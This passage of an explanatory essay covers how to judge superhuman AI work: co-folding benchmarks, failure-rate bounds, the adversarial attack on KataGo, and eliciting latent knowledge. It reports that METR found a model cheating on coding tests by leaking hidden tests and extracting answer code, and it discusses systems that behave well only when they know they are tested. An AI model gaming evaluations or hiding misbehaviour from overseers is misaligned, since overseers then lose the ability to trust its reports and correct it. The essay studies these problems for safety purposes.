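All four systems became less accurate as the test complexes became less similar to their training data. They usually found the right pocket but often put the ligand in it the wrong way. They did better with ligands that appear in many different proteins, such as the molecules that help enzymes work. Škrinjar and colleagues conclude that the systems largely memorise how ligands sit in pockets. A newer system, Boltz-2, had trained on more than 25,000 additional structures. More of the test complexes therefore resembled something in its training data, but the extra structures did not seem to help with the unfamiliar ones.

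An average score may therefore say more about the mix of targets than about the case a chemist cares about. Suppose a system succeeds on 90 percent of familiar complexes and 20 percent of unfamiliar ones. If a contest has 80 familiar complexes and 20 unfamiliar ones, the system will get

80 × 0.9 + 20 × 0.2 = 76

of them right. A chemist who works only on new kinds of complex should expect a success rate of 20 percent, not 76. More targets of the same mix would make the 76 percent more precise, but how many successes it takes to bound a failure rate is a separate question.

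Tests on other kinds of complex found the same decline. *Evaluating Deep Learning Based Structure Prediction Methods on Antibody-Antigen Complexes* reports that AlphaFold 3 did significantly worse on antibody-target complexes unlike any in its training data. *Molecular docking versus co-folding for protein–peptide pose prediction* (2026) reports that all the co-folding systems did much worse on complexes of proteins and peptides (short chains of amino acids) chosen to avoid overlap with the systems' training data. HADDOCK, an older kind of program that fits molecules together, found a high-quality answer on its first attempt for 73.7 percent of that set. But HADDOCK had an advantage because it started from proteins already in the shape they take when the peptide is bound.

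Another large test was more favourable to co-folding. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* (2026) covers a single protein, Mac1, with hundreds of different ligands. AlphaFold 3 put the centre of the ligand within 2.5 Å of its true position in 92 percent of the 489 structures suitable for comparison. Two similar systems did so in 90 and 91 percent, and a conventional program did so in 80 percent. This measure shows only that the ligand is in the right area, but the paper also concludes that the systems can accurately predict how ligands unlike those in their training data bind.

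These findings may conflict less than they seem to. Two molecules can have quite different chemical formulas and still sit in a pocket in much the same way. Škrinjar and colleagues found that a common measure of chemical similarity misses such cases, so some ligands that look chemically new could still sit in familiar positions. The Mac1 test also covers only one protein. It gives a chemist working on Mac1 good reason to use co-folding, but it provides little evidence about how the method would perform on a protein whose pocket resembles none in the training data.

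### Changing the chemistry

A sceptic can also alter a protein in a way that should change the answer and see whether the prediction changes. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, did this with CDK2, a protein that helps control cell division, and ATP, a molecule that binds to it. Some amino acids in CDK2's pocket are positively charged and help hold ATP, which is negatively charged. All four systems they tested predicted the natural complex correctly, AlphaFold 3 to within 0.2 Å.

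Masters and colleagues then replaced every amino acid lining the pocket with glycine, the smallest one, which removed almost everything that held ATP in place. All four systems still put ATP in the pocket. In another test, they used phenylalanine, a bulky amino acid that should have left no room for ATP. Two of the systems still put ATP entirely inside the pocket, and several predictions had atoms overlapping in physically impossible ways.

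CDK2 was in the systems' training data, so Masters and colleagues repeated the tests on a complex the systems had not been trained on, the protein MEK1 bound to a drug-like molecule. Three of the four systems predicted the natural complex correctly and kept predicting nearly the same position for the molecule after each change. The fourth predicted even the natural complex incorrectly.

They also ran AlphaFold 3 on 285 complexes. It placed the ligand correctly in many of the natural ones, but in more than half of those it still put the ligand in the same place after they disrupted the pocket. Its confidence score was a poor guide to these errors. Where the score was above 80 out of 100, AlphaFold 3 placed the ligand correctly in 78 percent of the natural complexes and still put it there in 42 to 52 percent of the disrupted ones. CASP's finding that AlphaFold can estimate its own accuracy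 therefore may not hold for proteins very different from those in the contest.

The systems did respond to some changes. Masters and colleagues took a protein that binds glucose and added small chemical groups to the sugar, one at a time, so that it could form fewer bonds with the protein's binding pocket. Chai-1 moved the sugar out of the pocket after the first addition. AlphaFold 3 moved it out gradually, while Boltz-1 kept even the fully altered sugar close to its original place.

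Masters and colleagues took the right answers for these tests from chemical principles rather than from experiments on each altered protein. For the most drastic changes, this is hardly a weakness, since ATP can't occupy a space that is already full. Chemists need to know whether a mutation will stop a drug from binding. Although nobody designing a drug would replace a whole pocket, a system that ignores the loss of an entire pocket is unlikely to be reliable about the loss of one amino acid.

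These tests resemble Poisson's challenge to Fresnel's theory, in which he derived a surprising consequence from its equations. Nobody can do that to AlphaFold with pencil and paper, but anybody can run it on a protein that its developers never considered. A sceptic needs to know enough chemistry to say what ought to happen, but doesn't need to know how the network works.

### Does predicting a structure explain folding?

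Biologists want to know what shape a protein chain folds into, why it takes that shape rather than another, and what steps it goes through to get there. CASP's structure scores measure only whether the shape is right.

AlphaFold 2 gets much of its information from evolution, which is one reason to doubt that it explains folding. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a change in one often survives only when the other changes to match. Comparing the same protein across many species can therefore show which parts touch, and a network can work out a shape from such clues without representing the forces that fold the chain. Masters and colleagues cite research concluding that AlphaFold is not learning the physics of folding, and other research attributing its predictions for proteins with two alternative folds to memorised structures. The weak results for antibodies fit this view, because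 an antibody and its target have not evolved together in a way that leaves such clues. *Dream-Folding-Bench*, by Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), also fits this view, as it found that coding agents (AI systems that write and run programs) predict structures reasonably well with access to databases of known proteins and much worse without them.

Other evidence suggests that the networks have learned some physics. AlphaFold 2 can pick out nearly the best of thousands of candidate structures for the same protein, so it has probably learned something about which arrangements of atoms are stable. Physicists try to calculate this from the forces between atoms. AlphaFold 3 relies less on evolutionary clues than AlphaFold 2 but is modestly more accurate. The glucose test shows that some systems respond to chemical changes roughly as they should.

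The evidence best fits a middle position. The networks seem to have learned regularities that agree with physics for molecules like those in their training data and often fail for others. The most successful group on immune complexes in 2024 combined a physics-based program with AlphaFold, and the best group on RNA also combined the two approaches. This suggests that physics can supply something the networks lack, although Kryshtafovych and colleagues say it is unclear how much physics contributed to the success on immune complexes.

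Whether a missing explanation matters depends on what a biologist wants to do with the structure. A biologist who wants the shape of a natural protein similar to many known ones can use AlphaFold's prediction without knowing why the protein folds that way. To predict what happens when the temperature rises or an amino acid changes, they need either a theory of the forces involved or a separate test on such cases.

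### A contest to design something new

CASP depends on answers that laboratories already have or will soon have, but in a design contest nobody has the answer in advance. In AIntibody, an international contest in designing antibodies with AI, judges have to make the proposed antibodies and measure how well they work, which costs far more than comparing two lists of atomic positions.

A design contest can recognise work that is better than anything people have made. A prediction in CASP can at best match the experimental structure, but an antibody can bind its target more strongly than any antibody the judges have seen. Aureka (2026), in *Aureka Wins the Global Blinded AI Antibody Benchmark*, claims something like this for a design that surpassed the best experimental result. The claim comes from the winning company's own press release, but another laboratory could check it by making the antibody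 and repeating the measurement.

The measurement covers only the properties the organisers chose to test. An antibody that binds strongly may also bind to something else in the body, or provoke an immune reaction that appears only after weeks of treatment. CASP's assessors can compare a prediction with the whole experimental structure, including parts nobody thought to ask about. Judges of an antibody have no complete answer like this, so they have to decide in advance which harms to look for.

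## When is a good record of results not enough?

Judges in an antibody contest can measure how strongly each design binds, and a design that fails costs them little more than laboratory time. Much of the work that people would want from a superhuman system is harder to test. An outcome check lets a judge manage without the concepts behind the work only under five conditions:

- The judge can observe the result. If a company promises to delete a customer's records, the customer sees the same thing whether or not it keeps a copy.
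- The result comes soon enough to act on. Asbestos insulation worked from the day builders installed it, but the cancers it causes usually appear decades after people breathe in the dust.
- People can survive a failure. Engineers can't test a dam above a city by raising the water until it breaks.
- The tests resemble the cases that matter. The co-folding systems that predict how drugs bind did well on familiar complexes and much worse on unfamiliar ones.
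- The measure tracks what people want. A call centre that rewards short calls will get them from staff who solve problems quickly and from staff who hang up.

CASP meets these conditions fairly well for natural proteins, so its assessors can ignore how AlphaFold works. Someone judging a new method may not know whether the tests resemble the cases that matter, because the resemblance depends on which features of a case affect the method's results.

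### How much does a clean record rule out?

Suppose a system completes n trials without a failure, and each trial has the same chance p of failing, whatever happens in the others. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record, set this chance to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

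p ≈ 3/n.

This is the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were any higher, a clean record of this length would occur less than 5 percent of the time.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 percent | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3 percent | 3,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in a million | 1 |

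After n trials with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the record can't show that. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials, or about four years for an overseer who can run and review 20 a day. A single failure along the way raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and the number of trials needed to about 47,000.

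The trials also have to be independent. If 30,000 trials consist of 300 tasks repeated 100 times each, a flaw that affects one kind of task will probably show up in all its repeats or in none. The 30,000 trials may then provide little more evidence than 300 independent trials, which would give a bound of 1 percent.

Even a long record of independent trials shows how a system performs only on the mix of cases in that record. Suppose a system always fails in a situation that comes up in one of every 1,000 ordinary uses. The chance that 100 trials miss that situation is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90 percent, and the chance that 1,000 trials miss it is about 37 percent. In ordinary use the failure may not matter much, since the system works 99.9 percent of the time. But an opponent who can create that situation on purpose can make the system fail almost every time.

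### How an amateur beat a superhuman Go program

Researchers found a flaw of this kind in KataGo, the strongest freely available program for playing Go. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, each trying to surround more territory than the other. A player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo learned by playing against itself, as AlphaZero did. It searches ahead using a neural network that suggests moves and estimates who is winning. It is much stronger than the best human players when it searches about 4,000 positions a move.

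In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could use that copy's network to evaluate any position, but could not read the network's internal numbers. Their first attacker got KataGo to pass while behind on points, which let the attacker end the game and win. It won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo playing without search. When the team barred KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

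By the 3/n rule, those 1,000 wins put KataGo's failure rate below 0.3 percent, but only against that attacker. The team then trained a new attacker against the repaired program, using about 14 percent as much computation as KataGo's own training. With KataGo searching about 4,000 positions a move, the new attacker won 96 percent of games against the repaired program and 97 percent against the ordinary version. KataGo still lost 72 percent of 50 games when it searched 10 million positions a move, which takes over an hour on good home hardware.

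The new attacker builds a small group of stones that can barely survive inside KataGo's territory. KataGo surrounds the group with a ring of stones, and the attacker loosely surrounds the ring. KataGo then plays elsewhere instead of saving the ring, and typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99 percent until a move or so before the attacker captures the ring.

The attacker is otherwise a poor player. In *Human games*, the team's collection of games against people, the Go novice Tony Wang beats it twice, by 65.5 and 36.5 points. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, studied the attacker's games and learned to use the trick without a computer's help. He won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and won even after letting it place nine extra stones at the start. PC Gamer's *A human has beat an AI in possibly the most complex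 board* cites a Financial Times report that he beat KataGo in 14 of 15 games. A much weaker player, ranked 5 kyu (an ordinary club level), also reported success with the trick, according to a reply in RobertJasiek's forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*.

### Why ordinary games had not revealed the flaw

KataGo's creator, David Wu, offers an explanation in the discussion under *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. Each layer of KataGo's network passes information from a point on the board only to its neighbours. To judge whether a group is safe, the network may add up the empty points beside it by passing a running total from stone to stone. This works for a group that branches like a tree, but in a ring the network can count the same points repeatedly as the total goes round. In Wu's tests, breaking the ring often corrected the misjudgment, even when the rest of the position stayed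 much the same.

Wu estimates that large rings whose safety is in doubt arise naturally in fewer than one in 1,000 games, so KataGo had little opportunity to learn a better method. In top professional play, a notable case comes up only every few years.

Wu had seen the problem before the attack. He wrote in RobertJasiek's thread that the misjudged positions were first noticed around 2020 or 2021, and that other leading Go programs made the same errors when he tested them on such positions. Enthusiasts and professionals had played and studied with KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had used the flaw to win games.

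The attacking program learned to exploit KataGo's flaw from wins and losses, which are outcome checks too, so nobody had to understand KataGo's network. Ordinary games tested KataGo in positions that arise when both players try to play well, whereas the attacking program searched for positions that KataGo plays badly. The flaw was easy to understand once the program had demonstrated it. KataGo lacked a concept that amateurs pick up easily, so a system can be superhuman overall and still misjudge something its judges can see.

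### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 percent of its practice games from positions that contained such rings. By May 2023 the original attacker lost all 50 games against a new version of KataGo that searched only 32 positions a move. Wang and colleagues then gave the attacker more training, and it won 47 percent of 400 games against the same version searching about 4,000 positions.

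Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three kinds of repair. One was the KataGo developers' own, which by then included more positions. A newly trained attacker still beat the May 2024 version of KataGo in 56 percent of games when KataGo searched 65,536 positions a move. Another attacker, which didn't use rings, got KataGo to give away two stones for nothing. It won 91 percent of games against a version from December 2023, but did worse when KataGo searched further.

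Tseng and colleagues tried another repair, putting KataGo through nine rounds in which an attacker looked for a weakness and KataGo trained against it. The final attacker won 42 percent of games against the final version of KataGo, which again searched 65,536 positions a move. The training did give some protection against a separate attacker, trained with less than 5 percent of the computation used to train that version, which won 81 percent of games when KataGo searched 512 positions a move but only 4 percent when it searched 4,096.

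Tseng and colleagues also built a Go program with a different type of network, a vision transformer, which doesn't restrict information to neighbouring points. It lost 78 percent of games to an attacker that used rings, so Wu's account of the network can't fully explain the flaw. They suspect that self-play causes it, because a program that always faces an opponent like itself may never explore such positions.

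They found that KataGo could learn to resist any particular attack with little compute, but new attackers kept finding variations that worked. To people, the variations look much alike and are about equally easy to defend against, so someone testing a repair might reasonably but wrongly assume that a program that handles one variation will handle another.

KataGo has continued to train since those tests, so the current version may be harder to beat in this way. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, won a match against it by two games to one, with a two-stone handicap in his favor. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that he had studied the program for months and won the last game by concentrating on territory and avoiding fights. The match shows that the best human player still needs a handicap to win by ordinary means, but it did not test whether the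 repairs would withstand a newly trained attacker.

### A score that depends on how the model got it

Go programs at least have an undisputed measure of success, because the rules determine who wins. The research organisation METR (2026) had no undisputed measure when it tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR estimates a model's 50 percent time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test uses more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

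GPT-5.6 Sol often passed by exploiting faults in the test or using methods that the task did not allow. In one task, its trial submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more of this behaviour in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. METR calls this cheating and normally counts such attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, and leaving them out gave 71 hours.

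None of these ways of scoring is clearly right. A model that copies an answer might have been able to work it out anyway, so counting every such attempt as a failure may understate what it can do. Counting them as successes treats copying an answer as solving the problem. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the 95 percent interval around the 71-hour estimate ran from 13 hours to 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. Instead, it judged from the general trend in AI and from other test scores supplied by OpenAI that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

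METR had to look at how the model had reached its results in order to interpret them. The concepts it already had were enough for this, since a programmer can tell whether a model copied an answer or worked it out. But if a model used a shortcut that relied on a concept the testers lacked, they might count the result as a success and have no reason to suspect the score.

METR thought it was a good sign that people had noticed the misbehaviour, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect more serious problems. But METR said that it might worry more if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. A cleaner record alone would not show whether a model had become more honest or better at hiding misbehaviour.

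### Results that come too late or only once

METR could run its tests again, but other results come only once or too late to use. After a single success, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is still 95 percent, since (1 − 0.95)¹ = 0.05. If a harm takes 20 years to appear and developers replace their systems every year, the first reliable record will be of a system 20 generations old.

One remedy is to measure something that appears sooner. In the 1980s, doctors gave some heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because patients with such heartbeats were more likely to die. The drugs did suppress the irregular heartbeats, but when researchers compared two of the drugs with a placebo, more patients died on the drugs than on the placebo. The quicker measure no longer indicated whether patients would survive, and doctors found this out only because the researchers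 also counted deaths.

Yudkowsky is mainly concerned with results that come only once, and he expects the first failure of a dangerously capable system to be final. In *AGI Ruin*, he accepts that people can learn a great deal from weaker systems beforehand. But the large actions he has in mind can't be rehearsed thousands of times, so whatever made the system safe in training would have to carry over to a very different situation.

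He gives several reasons why it might not. A more capable system has more options, so a problem may appear only at that level, or return after an initial fix. A system cannot seriously consider overpowering its operators until it has a real chance of succeeding. A system that understands its position can also behave well during tests because it knows they are tests, so a clean record would no longer be evidence of good intentions.

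KataGo is a mild example of a problem that returns after a repair, although no deception was involved. It also shows how much people can learn when failure does little harm, because each defeat was only a lost game and the researchers could try another repair.

### Trials in stages

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano agrees that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but argues that they can still learn by trial and error beforehand. They can study small-scale models of alignment failures, including systems that deliberately look better behaved than they are. He expects early powerful systems to train on small tasks with quick results and then combine those skills in large projects, at first with many people involved. He also sees no need for a sudden jump from weak to strong systems, because developers can keep training a system as its abilities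 gradually grow.

Overseers can arrange a system's work in the same way. Suppose an AI system plans repairs to a city's water network. Its first 300 repairs are small ones that engineers can quickly undo, and none fails, which puts the failure rate below about 1 percent. The city then allows 3,000 more, knowing that at a 1 percent rate about 30 would fail and that each failure would affect only a few streets. If none fails, the failure rate is below about 0.1 percent. At each stage the engineers risk only failures they can fix, and they never have to follow the system's reasoning.

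METR's findings give Christiano some support, since the misbehaviour was fairly open and was found in a model that METR did not think could fully automate AI research. But METR also observed the model reasoning about the test environment, which points to a weakness in his reply. If a system can tell a small trial from a large one, its good behaviour in the small trial is weak evidence of how it will behave in the large one. In the water network, the engineers might learn very little from 3,300 successful repairs about a repair that gives the system control of the whole supply.

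Some effects also appear only at full scale, even if the system isn't trying to deceive anyone. A navigation program might succeed in a trial by sending ten drivers down a fast side street, then jam the street by sending ten thousand the same way. The city can withdraw this advice the next day, but it could not take back a published recipe for a poison or recapture an engineered microbe that had spread.

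For a step that nobody can undo, overseers therefore need a reason beyond the record to think that the last stage will resemble the earlier ones. In the navigation example, it's easy to see why the last stage would differ, because everyone knows that a street has limited room. With a superhuman plan, the difference that matters might involve a concept the overseers don't have. They could still ask other AI systems to look for failures, as Wang and colleagues did with KataGo, but only in a simulation or a smaller trial, which might lack the feature that matters.

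Christiano expects companies to be able to build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so ordinary commercial failures won't force them to solve it in time. He thinks this makes the problem much harder for institutions but does not greatly change the science. A developer can stop between stages to investigate, but if the product already sells, the results so far may give it little reason to do so.

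## Can human concepts state everything that matters about superhuman work?

Overseers who test a system in stages still have to decide which harms to look for. In the 1920s refrigerators used gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could poison a family if they leaked. In 1928 the American chemist Thomas Midgley and his colleagues found a replacement, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). At a meeting of chemists in 1930, Midgley inhaled one of them and blew out a candle with it to show that it was neither poisonous nor flammable.

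The gas passed these tests because it hardly reacts with anything. For the same reason, leaked CFCs last for decades and drift up to the ozone layer, which absorbs most of the Sun's harmful ultraviolet light. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out what happens there. Ultraviolet light splits a chlorine atom off the CFC, and the atom takes part in two reactions:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

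The chlorine comes out of the reaction unchanged and can react again, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Only a year earlier, James Lovelock, who had measured a CFC in the air over the Atlantic, had written with two colleagues that it posed no conceivable hazard.

Chemists in 1930 already knew about chlorine, the ozone layer and sunburn. They could have understood the sentence "this gas will give more people skin cancer", though nobody could yet have explained why it was true. An AI system that had worked out the ozone chemistry by then could have warned them without teaching them any of it, but only if someone had asked a broad enough question and the system had answered truthfully in words they understood.

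### The guarded vault

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how developers could get such truthful answers. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond with machinery too complicated for the owner to follow. One part, the predictor, uses the camera's latest pictures to predict what the camera would show if the system carried out a given plan. People judge the predicted videos, and the system chooses plans whose videos look good. But a video of the diamond on its pedestal looks just as good if a thief has swapped in a fake or tampered with the camera.

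To predict the video correctly, the predictor has to represent the theft, so the information is somewhere inside it. Developers could try to extract this information by attaching a "reporter", a second output that draws on the predictor's internal calculations, and training the reporter to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

The predictor may represent the world in different terms from the owner. This difference is called an ontology mismatch, where an ontology is the set of objects, properties and categories that a person or an AI system uses to represent the world. In one of the report's examples, the owner thinks of the diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's pack or out of the country, while the predictor records what is at each point in space. Translating between these is easy, because one can find the point where the diamond is and check which of the owner's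 descriptions covers it. It would be much harder if nothing in the predictor corresponded to a diamond.

Developers can train the reporter only on cases where people know the answer. Two very different reporters would do equally well on them. A direct translator takes what the predictor represents about the vault and puts it in the owner's terms. A human simulator takes only the plan and the predicted video, and works out what a person who saw them would believe. Their answers to "Is the diamond still there?" would be:

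| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief clumsily puts a picture in front of the camera | A hand, then a picture of the diamond | No | No |
| A thief swaps in a perfect fake | The diamond | No | Yes |
| A thief hacks the camera by a method no person knows | The diamond | No | Yes |
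| Glare hides the diamond | What looks like an empty pedestal | Yes | No |

People can label the first three cases correctly, so both reporters score perfectly when trained on them. People can't reliably label the next two, which are the ones the owner most needs to know about. If a case like the last one gets into the training data with the label "no", training will favour the human simulator because that reporter reproduces the mistake.

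Christiano and colleagues want a method that works however the predictor represents the world, so they reject any proposal as soon as they can describe a plausible predictor for which it fails. They don't claim that training would usually produce a human simulator. Their standard is much stricter than the one engineers normally use, and a method that fails it might still work on the systems people build.

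### Attempts to tell the two reporters apart

A person could operate the vault's machinery, try to fool other people, and then label the result. Suppose the camera's software has 100 flaws that people could find, and the operator uses number 9. An observer who checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90 will notice nothing, so a reporter that copies the observer will give the wrong answer. But a reporter that predicts what people would believe if they checked all 100 will answer correctly. It will still miss an attack that depends on physics nobody knows, such as an undiscovered way to corrupt a computer's memory.

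AI assistants could perhaps teach people this physics first. Christiano and colleagues reply that training a network may produce some kinds of knowledge with far fewer resources than doing science. They suggest that a model able to explain why a protein folds as it does could take far more resources to train than a successor to AlphaFold that only predicts its shape. This supports the premise that new concepts take a lot of effort to grasp better than Yudkowsky's examples do. If they are right, the effort of learning the concepts (L) could exceed the effort of producing the work (G), because the system that produced the work never had to put its knowledge in a form that people can learn. They offer this as a possibility and don't estimate how common it would be.

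People might instead study the predictor's own model of the world. Christiano and colleagues compare this to aliens handing over the code for a simulation of our universe. People might have needed tens of thousands of years to discover its rules, but they could watch it run and perhaps find themselves in it within a few years. Once they had the right correspondence between the simulation and the world they know, it might be obvious that it was right. The researchers find this encouraging, but they want a procedure for recognising the correspondence in any model, and they don't have one.

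Another approach is to favour the simpler reporter, because a direct translator needs only a kind of dictionary, while a human simulator needs a whole model of how people think. But the dictionary gets longer as the predictor's ontology grows and diverges from the human one, and eventually it is longer than the model of a person.

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for new ideas and received 197 proposals. According to its *ELK prize results*, ARC awarded 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions, worth $274,000 in total, but found a counterexample to each of the main kinds of proposal. One prizewinning idea concerned a thief who puts up a screen showing a film of the diamond. In a series of thefts, the screen goes up in one second, then half a second, then a quarter, until it is too quick for the camera to catch. Asked whether the diamond is still there, a direct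 translator would answer "no" throughout, but a human simulator would suddenly switch to "yes". Developers could therefore penalise reporters whose answers jump when the world has barely changed. ARC replied that the predictor might store what it knows as sentences. Adding the word "not" would then barely change the predictor's internal state even though the world it described was very different, so a direct translator's answers would jump too.

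The Alignment Research Center later tried to avoid translation. Its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* returns to the vault example and looks for a way to distinguish a diamond that will stay there from one that will only appear to. The method would identify what normally causes the predictor to output a picture of the diamond, and raise an alarm when something else causes that output. The owner would not need to understand the new cause, but some new causes will be harmless, and the owner would still have to decide which alarms to ignore.

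### Goals stated in an ontology that turns out to be wrong

Even a perfect translator cannot answer a question that has no definite meaning in the better ontology. De Blanc (2011) discusses this problem for an AI system's goals in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. Suppose programmers tell a system to keep a region of space at a certain temperature and define temperature by the movement of atoms. If the system later adopts quantum physics, where atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined, it must translate the goal before it can act on it. The programmers could avoid this by defining the goal by the system's sensor readings, but de Blanc objects that they care about the world outside and that the system might manipulate the readings.

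He tests one solution on a simple case. A system believes it is in a corridor with four locations, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that there are five locations. De Blanc's program searches for a translation in each direction, from the new model to the old and back, so that each model reproduces the other's predictions as closely as possible. The best result in ten runs was approximately:

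| Location in the new model | Matching location in the old model |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

The right-hand end of the old corridor matches the right-hand end of the new one, so the goal of standing there carries over. But if the goal had been to stand in the third of the old corridor's four locations, the same translation would give location 4 in the new, longer corridor a value of 1 and location 3 a value of about 0.5. The program has no information about whether the programmers would have counted location 3, the middle of the new corridor. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would need too much computation for large ontologies.

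Wentworth (2020) applies the same reasoning to what people value in *The Pointers Problem*. People want others to be happy, not just to look happy, but they can only infer happiness from what they see and hear. The same is true of trees, cars and most other things they care about. The pointers problem is to find out which things in the world, if any, correspond to the things in people's mental picture of it. Trees are an easy case because they form a repeated pattern that even an alien could notice and use to make predictions. But if someone values the happiness of ghosts, there may be nothing in the world for the AI to promote.

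Phlogiston theory falls between these cases. A machine could have given Priestley the oxygen he called dephlogisticated air, but it could not have given him phlogiston, which does not exist.

Wentworth concludes that an AI system trying to help people will make their mistakes if it uses their model of the world, but if it uses a better one, some of the things they value may not be defined in it. Asking people to rank outcomes doesn't solve the problem. In his example, a system shows people pictures of possible worlds, and they rank a world low when the pictures include mass graves. The system may infer that people prefer killings that stay out of the news. Like the human simulator, it has learned what people conclude from the evidence they are shown.

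Christiano and colleagues limit their problem to straightforward questions about clear cases, such as whether the diamond is in the room, and hope that the answers will be enough to use AI safely. Such questions cover a lot, since an overseer can ask whether a plan will kill anyone, blind anyone or make the air unbreathable, whatever science the plan relies on. But they leave out whether a society transformed by AI would be good to live in, because people's concepts of freedom or a good life may not settle that even if they know all the facts.

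### How different will an AI system's concepts be?

An AI's thoughts should be fairly easy to translate into human concepts if it represents the world much as people do, but Yudkowsky expects that it won't. In item 33 of *AGI Ruin*, he writes that an AI is "utterly alien on a staggering scale" and does not build its thoughts from human concepts. He adds that even if people could see what lay behind the numbers in a model such as GPT-3, it probably wouldn't translate well into anything they could understand.

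Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis says that many human concepts, such as "tree", summarise patterns that any capable learner would find useful for prediction. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth (2024) attributes most of his disagreement with Yudkowsky to this hypothesis. If it is true, most human concepts have a reasonably short and reliable translation into a powerful AI's ontology. If it is completely false, he thinks a 99 percent chance of catastrophe would be reasonable. He gives Yudkowsky's view about a 10 to 20 percent chance of being right.

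Yudkowsky's reply under the post is more moderate than item 33. He would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in an AI, because electrons are part of the environment any learner has to predict. He expects larger differences in concepts that involve possible actions, and the largest in concepts that depend on the thinker's own workings. His example is the concept "easy to understand", which an AI that does not experience effort might lack. It might instead classify problems by which of seven methods solves them. He thinks human values are largely of this kind, and so is corrigibility, an AI system's willingness to let people correct it.

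Another participant in the discussion argued that a system that predicts people will need to represent their values, because people act on them. This seems right, but the danger in the vault remains. A system can represent human values accurately while pursuing something else, and it can use the same knowledge to predict what people will believe. Yudkowsky also suspects that he and Wentworth disagree more about whether developers can aim a system at a chosen concept at all. Wentworth replied that he doesn't expect ordinary training to do this either.

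Christiano considers item 33 wildly overconfident. In disagreement 22 of *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he expects AI systems to do recognisable science and to have large effects through their speed and low cost. He also suggests that they may learn much of how to think by predicting what people write. That could be true even if language captures human thought very poorly, because a system that predicts text gets almost immediate feedback. He had also written that AI could make human alignment researchers obsolete before it needed a superhuman understanding of much of the world, but he agreed that this was incorrect when a commenter questioned it. He still thinks that such systems could contribute more than people do, but expects people to have something to add.

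Yudkowsky and Christiano can both be right if they are describing different systems. A model that learns from human writing may start with mostly human concepts and acquire others as developers train it directly on results. Overseers would then find the model easiest to understand early on, when its work is least likely to need new concepts.

### Do AI models converge on the same representations?

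If natural abstraction is right, separately trained AI models should come to represent the world in similar ways. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that they do, and that the similarity grows as models become more capable. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's idea that the things we see are shadows of a single reality.

Researchers can test it with photographs and their captions. They run the photographs through a vision model and the captions through a language model, and record the list of numbers each model produces for each item. For every item, they find its nearest neighbours in each model and count how many the two models have in common. If the vision model's ten nearest neighbours for a photograph of a dog include three of the language model's ten for its caption, the overlap is 3/10. For two unrelated models, the expected overlap is

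k / (n − 1),

where k is the number of neighbours and n is the number of items. With 10 neighbours and 1,001 items, this is 1 percent.

Other measures compare all the distances between items at once. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that larger models score higher on these measures partly by chance. Chance similarity increases with the length of the lists of numbers. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives two 12-layer models 144 chances of a lucky match and two 40-layer models 1,600. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched their photographs, and counted only similarity above the level that remained after shuffling. Most of the trend towards a shared overall structure disappeared. Items still had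 similar neighbours in different models, but the distances between those neighbours did not match.

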